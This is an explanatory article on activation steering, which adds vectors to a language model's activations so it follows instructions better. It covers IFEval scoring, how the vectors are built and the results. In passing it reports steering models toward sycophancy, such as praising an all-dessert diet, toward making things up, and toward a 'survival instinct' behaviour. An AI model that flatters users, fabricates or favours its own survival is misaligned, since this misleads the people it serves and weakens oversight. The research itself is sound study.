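# Improving instruction-following in language models through activation steering

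## What do "instruction-following" and "activation steering" mean?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Researchers first used activation steering to shift broad qualities of a text, such as its sentiment or topic. They have since used it to improve instruction-following, because models sometimes fail to follow requests such as answering in JSON, a format that other programs can read, or in at most three sentences.

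### Instructions and base queries

In research on activation steering, "instruction-following" usually means something narrower than answering any request. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) defines an instruction as a constraint on one aspect of the output, which a user can attach to many different requests. For example, a user could add the instruction "Ensuring the output is valid JSON" to the base query "List some facts about Lionel Messi". Instructions can govern format, as this one does, length ("Answer using at most three sentences"), or wording ("Do not include the word *AI* in the answer").

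This definition separates following instructions from knowing the facts. A model that knows nothing about Messi may still return valid JSON when asked about him. The definition also makes many instructions easy to check, since a few lines of code can count sentences or search for a forbidden word.

### IFEval and its four scores

The standard test, IFEval, uses checks of this sort. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* because human graders are slow and expensive, and language models make mistakes when they grade. They left out requests like "write with a funny tone", where people disagree about what counts, and kept 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, including word counts, forbidden words, numbers of bullet points, all-lowercase text, JSON, a fixed closing phrase and the use of one named language. To make the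 541 prompts, they added one to three randomly chosen instructions to each base query, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

A program that checks answers literally will sometimes fail a good one. A model asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the phrase in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text make a simple string match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score alongside the strict one. The loose check tries eight versions of the answer: the original, and every combination of removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (which tends to be an opener like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line. If any version passes, the instruction counts as followed. The loose check also passes some bad answers, such as one that meets a word limit only after its first line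 is deleted.

Accuracy also depends on the unit of counting. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that pass. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which every instruction passes. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a public implementation of the test, illustrates the difference with a request for a summary of at least 300 words of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Suppose a model writes 350 words with three highlights, and the only comma is in its opening line, "Sure, here is the summary:".

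| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompt-level | fail | pass |

On the full benchmark in 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by the strictest of the four measures (prompt-level, strict) and 85.4% by the most lenient, on the same answers. None of the four measures assesses the quality of the answers. Percentages from different papers are often not comparable because the papers report different measures. Stolfo and colleagues report loose accuracy for format instructions, while *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only prompt-level strict accuracy.

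### Why trained models still miss instructions

Developers train chat models to follow requests in a stage called instruction tuning. The trained models follow one simple instruction well but do worse as instructions are added, partly because errors compound. If a model follows each of ten instructions 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will follow all ten in only about 35% of its answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same pattern in its experiments. As instructions were added, prompt-level accuracy (the share of answers that follow every instruction) fell steadily, while instruction-level accuracy (the share of individual instructions followed) fell much less.

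Models also follow each instruction less reliably when they are given more of them. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Kutomanov also ran a simpler experiment, in which each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could follow about 37 or 38 such rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

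Stronger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had 17 models draft documents under constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one named section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document. No model scored above 0.85 on any set of whole-document tasks. Grading errors may explain some of the lost points, because a language model judged some of the constraints and did not always agree with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match).

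Long contexts are another source of failure. Kutomanov describes a test that scattered requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. The share of requirements that three models fulfilled fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average. So the models were able to meet many of the requirements they had missed, but had failed to apply them when they were given only earlier in the conversation.

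*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) calls the gradual loss "instruction drift", and it shows up in several settings:

- Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, strung IFEval-style queries into five-turn conversations, and accuracy dropped by 18.2% on average across the turns.
- In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), most models ended below 60% accuracy.
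- Drift also occurs within a single long answer. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) set a task of 500 sections, 100 of them with a constraint, and no model delivered more than 40 of the 100.

A plausible explanation is dilution. A model spreads a fixed amount of attention over all the text so far, so the prompt's share tends to shrink as the text grows. If the model spread attention evenly, a 50-token prompt (a token is a word or part of a word) would receive half of it after 50 further tokens and 5% after 950. Real models do not spread attention evenly, but Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found a similar fading. The trace that a prompt leaves in a trained model's internal state shrinks roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers, so each doubling of the text removes about a third of it.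 Xiang measured this in small open models reading human-written text, and a fading trace does not necessarily mean that a model stops following the instruction. But when Xiang gave the prompt a mild boost in attention that grew with the length of the text, the models followed instructions better, although they also began to repeat the instruction in their answers.

### The parts of a model that steering changes

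Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

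Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on every token separately, and attention moves information between tokens. For attention, the model computes three smaller vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ give a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

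Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over token $i$ and all earlier tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values. A layer does this in many parallel units called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Because the attention weights add up to 1, giving more attention to the instruction leaves less for the rest of the text, including the user's question.

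The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. Kang and Kim (2026) describe this store, called the KV cache, in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. The model fills the cache once for the whole prompt, then adds one key and one value per layer for each new token. An instruction in the prompt therefore affects the answer through its stored keys and values, either directly or through later tokens that attended to them.

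### Two families of methods

Vector steering acts on the residual stream. In the common form that Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write down, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha z$$

where $h$ is the original activation of a token at some layer, $z$ is a direction associated with the behaviour that the experimenter wants, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. The usual way to find $z$ is to compare the model's activations on prompts with and without the instruction.

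Attention steering instead makes the model attend more to the tokens that state the instruction. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant $B$ to those tokens' attention scores before the softmax, which multiplies their softmax numerators by $e^B$. If the instruction holds 5% of the attention and $B$ is large enough to double its numerator, its share rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 9.5%. Kang and Kim get a related effect by scaling the instruction's stored keys.

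Researchers use these terms differently. Kang and Kim use "activation steering" for both families. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes it as adding a vector, and Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, also distinguish it from "attention steering". Guardieiro and colleagues call the vector methods "latent steering". The broader usage is more useful for comparing methods, because both families act while the model generates text and neither changes its weights.

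### Where steering vectors came from

Early methods for steering a language model through its activations needed either a separately trained classifier or a new optimisation run for each vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called activation addition that needs only two short prompts. For example, it runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, and adds the scaled difference while the model continues some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

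A vector from one pair of prompts is quite noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the behaviour they wanted to capture and one for its opposite. They did this for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user says). Given the claim that people should eat only dessert, a Llama 2 model produced praise for the idea when they added the sycophancy vector and a warning about sugar and fat when they subtracted it.

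The effects varied by behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the sycophancy vector barely changed the multiple-choice score (0.63 before, 0.60 after), while a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised its score from 0.57 to 0.83. The corrigibility vector still helped when the prompt already asked for corrigible behaviour, raising the score from 0.79 to 0.93.

Sentiment and sycophancy are matters of degree, so a somewhat warmer answer counts as a success. An instruction like "at most three sentences" is either followed or not, and it has many variants, such as a different number of sentences or a word limit. When Stolfo and colleagues began studying steering for these instructions, it was still unclear whether models represent them as directions.

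### Replacing an instruction or reinforcing it

Their experiments, like many later ones, use the same vector to test two different questions. The first is whether the vector can replace a written instruction. To test this, the experimenter deletes the instruction from the prompt, leaves the base query and adds the vector. Without the vector, the model passes about 10% of the format checks on these prompts by luck, for example when it happens to rephrase a sentence without commas. A higher pass rate with the vector is evidence that the vector carries the content of the instruction. It is little evidence that the vector is useful, because the user could simply have written the instruction, and the vector would have to work as well as that.

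Steering can also be used to reinforce an instruction that is already in the prompt. The four models that Stolfo and colleagues tested followed between 60% and 90% of the written format instructions without steering, so there is less to gain. But any gain is more valuable to a user, because it corrects failures that the written instruction did not prevent. Attention steering can only be used this way, since it needs the words of the instruction to be in the prompt, while vector steering can also be tried when the instruction is absent. Raising compliance from 10% to 30% without the written instruction may be less useful in practice than adding a few points to 80% with it.

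## How is a steering vector for an instruction built and applied?

Stolfo and colleagues build a steering vector from pairs of prompts, using much the same method whether the vector will replace a written instruction or reinforce one.

### From pairs of prompts to a direction

The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the instruction. IFEval does not supply such pairs, because many of its prompts contain several instructions. Stolfo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o remove the instructions from each prompt to leave a base query, then add each format instruction to each base query, one at a time. For example, the IFEval prompt about Raymond III of Tripoli yields a plain request for a summary and the same request followed by "Do not use any commas." Stolfo and colleagues removed any combination of query and instruction that also occurs in the test set.

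The model then processes both prompts without answering them, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the last token of each. In a chat model, this token is usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The marker is the same in every prompt, so any difference between the two recordings must come from the earlier text, which reaches the marker through attention. The model also computes the first word of its answer at this position, so the recording should reflect how it is about to respond.

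Stolfo and colleagues checked that the instruction is detectable in the model's activations. In Phi-3 Mini, one of the four small open models they used, unrelated queries had more similar activations when they shared an instruction to use quotation marks than when they lacked it. An instruction to answer in Urdu had a stronger effect. Different queries that shared it had more similar activations than the same query with and without it.

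Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the recording for base query $i$ at a given layer, and $\mathbf{x}_i^{+}$ the recording for the same query with the instruction. The difference-in-means over $N$ pairs, and the direction $\mathbf{u}$ that results from scaling it to length 1, are

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}_i^{+} - \mathbf{x}_i\right), \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

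A made-up two-dimensional example shows what the averaging does. Suppose three pairs give the differences (40, 6), (36, −8) and (38, 2). The first number is similar each time, as one would expect if it reflects the instruction. The second depends on the query and averages to zero. So $\mathbf{v}$ is (38, 0), its length is 38, and $\mathbf{u}$ is (1, 0). In a real residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions, averaging shrinks the query-specific parts but doesn't eliminate them.

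One can inspect the direction by passing it through the model's final step, which converts a vector into scores for the next token. The JSON vector from Phi-3 gives high scores to an opening brace and "json". The Urdu vector gives high scores to "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it may encode topics associated with the language as well as the language itself.

### Setting the coefficient

A constant coefficient pushes every token equally hard, including tokens that need no push. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues instead compute the coefficient $c$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ that they are about to change:

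$$c = \bar{z} - \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{x}_i^{+}\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

The product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is the projection of the activation, meaning how far it already lies along the direction. The target $\bar{z}$ is the average projection of the prompts that contain the instruction. (It is a single number, unrelated to the direction written as $z$ in the general formula for vector steering.) The steered activation is $\mathbf{x} + c\mathbf{u}$, and since $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1, its projection is

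$$(\mathbf{x} + c\mathbf{u})\cdot\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} + c = \bar{z}$$

So every token ends up at the same position along $\mathbf{u}$, and its components orthogonal to $\mathbf{u}$ don't change. If the target $\bar{z}$ is 50, a token with a projection of 12 gets a coefficient of 38, and a token with a projection of 60 gets −10. A constant coefficient of 38 would move the second token to 98.

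The rule behaves differently depending on whether the prompt contains the instruction. If it does not, the average coefficient at the last input token, taken over the base queries used to build the vector, is

$$\bar{z} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} = \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$$

When the prompt lacks the instruction, steering adds, on average, exactly the difference that the written instruction made at that token. When the prompt contains the instruction, the average coefficient at that token is zero, by the definition of $\bar{z}$. The effect of steering then comes from prompts in which the instruction registered weakly and from other tokens, whose projections can be far from the target.

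Stolfo and colleagues add $c\mathbf{u}$ at a single layer, which changes the input to later layers. They add it at every token position to counter instruction drift. A weakness is that the target comes only from the last input token, and a token in the middle of a good JSON answer may not have the same projection as the marker before the answer. Stolfo and colleagues suggest varying the strength over the course of an answer, and later methods learn a coefficient for each token.

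### Choosing the layer

The formula gives a different vector at each layer but no way to tell which one will work. Stolfo and colleagues therefore tried a range of layers for each instruction and measured how many of eight validation prompts the steered model answered correctly, both with and without the written instruction. The coefficient rule shortens the search because it leaves only one strength to try at each layer.

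Since format checks ignore the quality of an answer, they also scored each answer with GPT-2, a small older model, by its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigned to token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the text was about as predictable as a series of choices among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity is the warning sign here, although high perplexity is often treated as a sign of bad text, because an oversteered model tends to repeat itself and repetition is easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues rejected any layer at which even one validation answer fell below 2.5. From the remaining layers, they chose the one with the highest accuracy, or the earliest if there was a tie. If no layer beat the unsteered model, they did not steer for that instruction.

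The choices for Phi-3 Mini and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers, show how much the result varies:

| Instruction | Phi-3, not in prompt | Phi-3, in prompt | Mistral, not in prompt | Mistral, in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 18 | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| All capitals | 28 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| No commas | 10 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Highlighted sections | 26 | 18 | 24 | 26 |
| JSON | none | 6 | 16 | none |
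| One of three fixed answers | none | none | none | none |

Some of this spread is probably noise. With only eight prompts, each answer changes accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, so a single answer can decide which layer is chosen. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that the perplexity check can miss factual and logical errors. They also cut validation answers off at 384 tokens, against 2,048 in the format tests, so the check would miss a model that starts repeating itself late in a long answer.

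A full search is more expensive when the strength is also unknown. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, needed 110 steered runs per behaviour to try 22 layers at five strengths each. They tested a shortcut that uses only the activations already recorded for building the vector. At each layer, they project the positive and negative examples onto the steering direction and compute the discriminability index,

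$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{+}^{2} + \sigma_{-}^{2}\right)}}$$

where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the mean projections of the two groups, and $\sigma_{+}$ and $\sigma_{-}$ their standard deviations. If prompts with an instruction project to 50 on average and prompts without it to 12, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10, then $d'$ is 3.8. A high value means that the groups barely overlap.

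They then steered only at the layers with the highest $d'$. For vectors read at the end of the prompt, as in the method of Stolfo and colleagues, steering at the single layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 80% of the improvement the full search found. Trying the top three layers gave 99%, with 15 runs instead of 110. Using only the top layer sometimes failed badly. When they steered Llama 3.1 towards making things up, that layer scored 0.44 out of 1, while the best layer scored 0.97.

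These experiments covered five broad behaviours, including sycophancy and short-sighted choices, so the shortcut remains untested on format instructions. Researchers also disagree about how well separation predicts steering success in general. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that better-separated behaviours were easier to steer, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes that measures of separation predict success poorly. Hundia and colleagues use separation only to rank the layers for one behaviour, which is a less demanding use.

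### How much data a vector needs

Stolfo and colleagues had about 450 examples for each format instruction, which they used for both building the vector and validation. They used only 20 examples for each keyword. They did not test how the number of examples affects the result.

If the query-specific parts of the differences are independent, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. A vector from 20 pairs would then be almost five times as noisy as one from 450.

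Braun measured how many pairs a steering vector needs before its direction stabilises, using Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviours. For each behaviour, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from smaller random samples using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most behaviours, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures somewhat overstate the stability, because Braun drew the samples from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

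A noisy vector can still steer a model, but it may need a smaller coefficient. *What Can We Actually Steer?* built vectors for a "vegan" persona from datasets of different sizes. Those from small datasets worked best at low coefficients. With more data, the effect kept growing at higher coefficients, and it took a larger coefficient to make the text break down. This is plausible because a larger coefficient amplifies the noise in the vector along with the signal.

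Stolfo and colleagues kept every pair, including those in which the model would have ignored the written instruction. Such pairs could weaken the vector. Filtering them out would require generating and checking an answer for each prompt, whereas the current method needs only one pass over each prompt and no training.

### Variants for length and keywords

Building a separate vector for every possible length limit would be impractical, so Stolfo and colleagues built one general vector for conciseness. They appended phrases such as "Be concise" or "The answer should be brief" to 50 base queries. They then used the resulting vector with limits it was not built for, such as "at most 3 sentences".

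Here they set the coefficient by hand, since brevity is a matter of degree and no one target suits every request. In one example they asked Phi-3 for a film plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower, and increased the coefficient step by step:

| Coefficient | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The coefficient adjusts the strength of the steering, but its value does not correspond to a number of sentences. The experiments used the same coefficient of 20 for limits of one to five sentences, and only the written instruction specified the exact limit.

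Each keyword needs its own vector, because a vector for "include the word *fish*" doesn't work for other words. Stolfo and colleagues built each one by appending requests for the word to 20 random base queries, most of them on unrelated topics. This takes 40 short passes through the model, few enough to run when the user's request arrives.

The coefficient rule worked less well for keywords, sometimes giving a value too low to change the output, particularly in Gemma 2 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that this is because the rule uses an average, while the coefficient needed varies widely: it is small for a word that suits the topic and much larger for one that does not. They therefore used the average coefficient only as a starting point. For Phi-3 it was about 42 at one layer and 52 at another, and they tried 40, 60, 80 and 100 at each of three layers. They chose among the combinations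 using 276 pairs of a question and a word, which GPT-4o had written for the purpose, and a stricter perplexity limit of 4.

For forbidden words, the vectors for including those words were subtracted. Vectors built from prompts like "do not use the word *fish*" often made the word more likely, presumably because the prompt mentions it.

### Which text to read the activations from

Stolfo and colleagues read the activations just before the model answers. Many other researchers read them from text that already shows the desired behaviour, for example by averaging the activations over the tokens of a cheerful answer to get a vector for cheerfulness. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) compared these sources directly.

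They used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets. The targets were mentioning a given thing such as coffee or a cat, adopting a mood or style, refusing to answer, and giving nonsensical answers. None was a format instruction of the kind IFEval tests, although an emoji-heavy style comes close. For each target they built vectors from 16 source prompts, changed only the text and the tokens from which they took the activations, and searched the same range of layers and strengths every time. A steered answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the target and was still readable. The average success rates were:

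| Source text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the instruction | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer alone | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Reading the prompt alone at its last token, as Stolfo and colleagues do, worked best. Using answers alone worked worst, although they are the clearest examples of the behaviour. These scores come from the best setting in each search, so Ye and colleagues also chose settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. The prompt alone still beat the average over answers by 20 to 29 points.

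They think a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that the activations contain less of this information once the model has done it. They tested this on tasks where it is easy to separate before from after, such as giving the opposite of a word. The model has to work out the opposite of "big" before it answers "small", and that work is finished once it has answered. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors read from text that included it. The separation is less clear in a style task, since a model halfway through a cheerful answer is also about to write more of it. That would explain why averaging over prompt and answer works fairly well. When Ye and colleagues took these averaged vectors and removed the direction found just before the answer, success fell by 8 to 22 points.

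The last prompt token does not always give the best vector. Averaging over prompt and answer was slightly better in Qwen 2.5 (0.53 against 0.51). It was also slightly better in Gemma 2 9B for difference-in-means vectors, which Stolfo and colleagues use (0.79 against 0.77). The results of Hundia and colleagues also suggest that any advantage is small. At the best layer, vectors from the end of the prompt scored 0.95 on average across their models and behaviours, against 0.89 for vectors averaged over the answer, but the whole gap came from one behaviour, the survival instinct. Vectors from the last token of the answer scored only 0.71. Braun compared seven prompt formats on multiple-choice questions and found that they gave vectors with different directions but similar performance.

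Chat templates end the prompt with several tokens, so even taking activations from the end of the prompt requires choosing a token. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares four of these tokens across 512 concepts and reports very large differences in steering performance. Its method uses the model's attention to choose the token separately at each layer.

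How well a steering vector works also depends on which activation is subtracted. The activation just before an answer reflects the user's question and the chat format as well as the instruction. Ye and colleagues remove the effects of the question and format by subtracting the activation for the same question without the instruction, which they call tail subtraction. This raised the success of averaged vectors by 14 to 26 points, depending on the model, compared with subtracting activations from prompts for a neutral or opposite behaviour. Stolfo and colleagues had already built their pairs in much the same way, subtracting the activation for the base query. Ye and colleagues also included three worked examples in their prompts and, for most targets, the opening words of an answer. In their tests, these prompts gave better vectors than the instruction alone.

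## How much did steering vectors improve instruction-following when first tested?

In Stolfo and colleagues' tests, steering raised the share of format instructions that models followed from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt left the instructions out. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the prompt already included them. Steering also helped models keep to length limits and avoid forbidden words. For required words, the gains were too small to rule out chance.

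These results date from 2024 and 2025. Stolfo and colleagues presented them at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and released their code that March. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, which were small even then. The results are weak evidence about today's leading models, which are much larger and miss fewer instructions without steering.

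Each model answered every test prompt once with steering and once without. The models always chose the most likely next token, so none of the differences between the two answers come from random sampling.

### When does a gain count as significant?

Since the steered and unsteered models answer the same prompts, Stolfo and colleagues compare them with McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt where steering made no difference to the result. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that pass only with steering, and $c$ the number that pass only without it. If steering had no real effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test, in its usual two-sided form, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

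$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,\,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Stolfo and colleagues call a gain significant if $p$ is below 0.01. If steering fixes eight prompts and breaks none, $p$ is 2/256, or about 0.008, but if it fixes only seven, $p$ is 0.016. A significant gain therefore means that steering fixed at least eight more prompts than it broke. That is 5 percentage points on the 163 format prompts, 4 points on the 200 length queries and 9 points on the 86 prompts that require a particular word. The test could easily miss a real but modest gain, especially on the prompts that require a particular word.

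The table counts the significant gains in each experiment:

| Instruction | Models | Prompts | Significant, not in prompt | Significant, in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | all four | 163 | 4 of 4 models | 1 of 4 models |
| Maximum length | Phi-3 | 200 per limit | not tested | 5 of 5 limits |
| Exact length | Phi-3 | 200 per length | not tested | 4 of 5 lengths |
| Include a word | Phi-3, Gemma 2 2B | 86 | 0 of 2 models | 0 of 2 models |
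| Exclude a word | Phi-3, Gemma 2 2B | 117 | 2 of 2 models | 1 of 2 models |

Seventeen of the 26 comparisons are significant. If steering did nothing, one would expect fewer than one, so chance can't explain the overall pattern.

However, the test covers only whether answers pass the check, not how good they are. It also treats prompts as independent, but prompts with the same format instruction share a vector and so tend to pass or fail together. The $p$-values therefore make the evidence that steering would help with a new kind of instruction look stronger than it is.

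### Format instructions

The 163 format prompts come from IFEval and cover 13 kinds of instruction, 12 for formats and one for answering in a given language. When the prompts omitted the written instruction, a rise from 10% to 30% meant that a model followed the intended instruction on about 33 more prompts. The increase was significant in all four models, which is good evidence that the vectors carry some of the content of the instructions.

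Written instructions without steering gave instruction-following rates of 60% to 90%. Steering vectors alone produced roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the improvement that written instructions did.

The average also conceals large differences between instructions, partly because Stolfo and colleagues did not steer where no layer had helped in validation. Leaving languages aside, the number of instructions they steered for was:

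| Model | Not in prompt | In prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The two runs gave identical answers for the remaining instructions, so the average gain where steering was active must have been larger than the overall 20 points.

Stolfo and colleagues describe a noticeable improvement in two of the four models when the prompt included the instruction, but they mark only Phi-3's as significant. One reason is that the models had less room to improve. A model that passes 90% of the 163 prompts fails only about 16, so to reach significance, steering would have to fix half of these failures without causing new ones. The models had almost no room to improve on language instructions, since they usually answered in the requested language anyway.

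Stolfo and colleagues show these results as bar charts. Heyman and Vandeputte, who later used the same test to evaluate a method of their own, list exact scores for the original experiments:

| Model | Steering alone | Steering plus written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 30.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.1% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 86.6% |

These are macro-averages of the accuracy on each type of instruction, so every type counts equally, however many prompts it has. This may partly explain why Mistral's 14.1% is so far below the roughly 30% that Stolfo and colleagues give for all four models.

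In Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun of the original method, steering added 9.2 points over the written instruction alone for Phi-3, 12.2 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.7 for Mistral and 3.0 for Gemma 2 9B. This fits the original description of a noticeable gain in two models and suggests that Gemma 2 2B was the second. The rerun gives a fairer comparison than the original steering scores because Heyman and Vandeputte's scores for the written instruction alone (72.5% for Phi-3, for example) appear to come from their own runs. Subtracting them from the original steering scores would mix two experiments.

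### Length limits

For length instructions, Stolfo and colleagues tested only whether steering helps a model follow a limit already written in the prompt. Phi-3 answered the same 200 base queries under each of five limits, from "at most one sentence" to "at most five". Adding the general conciseness vector at layer 12, with a coefficient of 20, significantly increased compliance at every limit.

This is the most consistent result in the study, but also one of the easiest to get, because anything that shortens answers will help a model stay under a maximum. The five tests also share one vector and one set of queries, so they are not independent. Stolfo and colleagues did not check whether adding "Be concise" to the prompt would have worked as well. Under the five-sentence limit, the steered answers were shorter on average but still varied in length, so the vector did not simply reduce every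 answer to a single sentence.

They also tested the vector without a written length limit, varying its coefficient on 50 base queries. Higher coefficients gave shorter answers across the set, as they did for the film plot. Even the 23-word version of the plot, a single sentence about a girl who saves her village, includes a dream, a fight and a superpower. With a vector built from requests for long answers, answers grew longer as the coefficient rose.

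An exact length is harder to hit than a maximum, because a model can also fail by writing too little. Stolfo and colleagues built a separate vector for each length from one to five sentences, and kept the same layer and coefficient. The gains were significant for one to four sentences but not for five. Steering made four-sentence answers more common when the instruction asked for four, so the vectors did more than shorten the text. However, the prompt always stated the number too, so the experiment does not show that a vector could convey it alone.

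### Required and forbidden words

Some IFEval prompts require or forbid several keywords at once. Stolfo and colleagues split these into prompts with one keyword each, which gave 86 prompts that require a word and 117 that forbid one. They tested Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B on these prompts, with and without the written instruction.

One of the prompts is a request for the steps to document a "GM" in the business software SAP, with an instruction not to use the word "step". Without steering, the model wrote a guide that closed with "By following these steps". With the same prompt and the vector for "step" subtracted, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide" instead.

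Across all 117 prompts, subtracting the vector made both models avoid the word significantly more often when the prompt did not forbid it. When the prompt did forbid it, the improvement was significant only in Gemma 2 2B. Phi-3 already avoided the word more often with the written instruction alone, which left less room for improvement.

On instructions to include particular words, accuracy rose in both models and both settings, but none of the four increases was statistically significant. Stolfo and colleagues call the increase notable. With only 86 prompts, even a rise of 8 points would not have been significant, so the true effect could be useful or very small.

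Excluding a word took stronger steering than including one. The coefficients selected in the validation search were 40 for Phi-3 and 80 for Gemma 2 2B for including a word, and −100 and −120 for excluding one. This is probably because a required word has to appear only once, while a forbidden word must be avoided throughout the answer. The exclusion coefficients were also the strongest tested, so even stronger steering might have raised accuracy further while lowering the quality of the answers.

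### Transfer from tuned models to base models

A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but hasn't been instruction-tuned, and it does what a prompt asks much less reliably than a tuned model. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether vectors from a tuned model could help its base version follow instructions. They steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on the format prompts with two sets of vectors, one built from the base model's activations and one from the tuned model's.

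The tuned models' vectors improved both base models, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. In the 2B model, they outperformed the base model's own vectors in both settings. Stolfo and colleagues do not report this advantage for the 9B model. When they added the tuned 9B model's conciseness vector to the base version, its answers became shorter as the coefficient rose.

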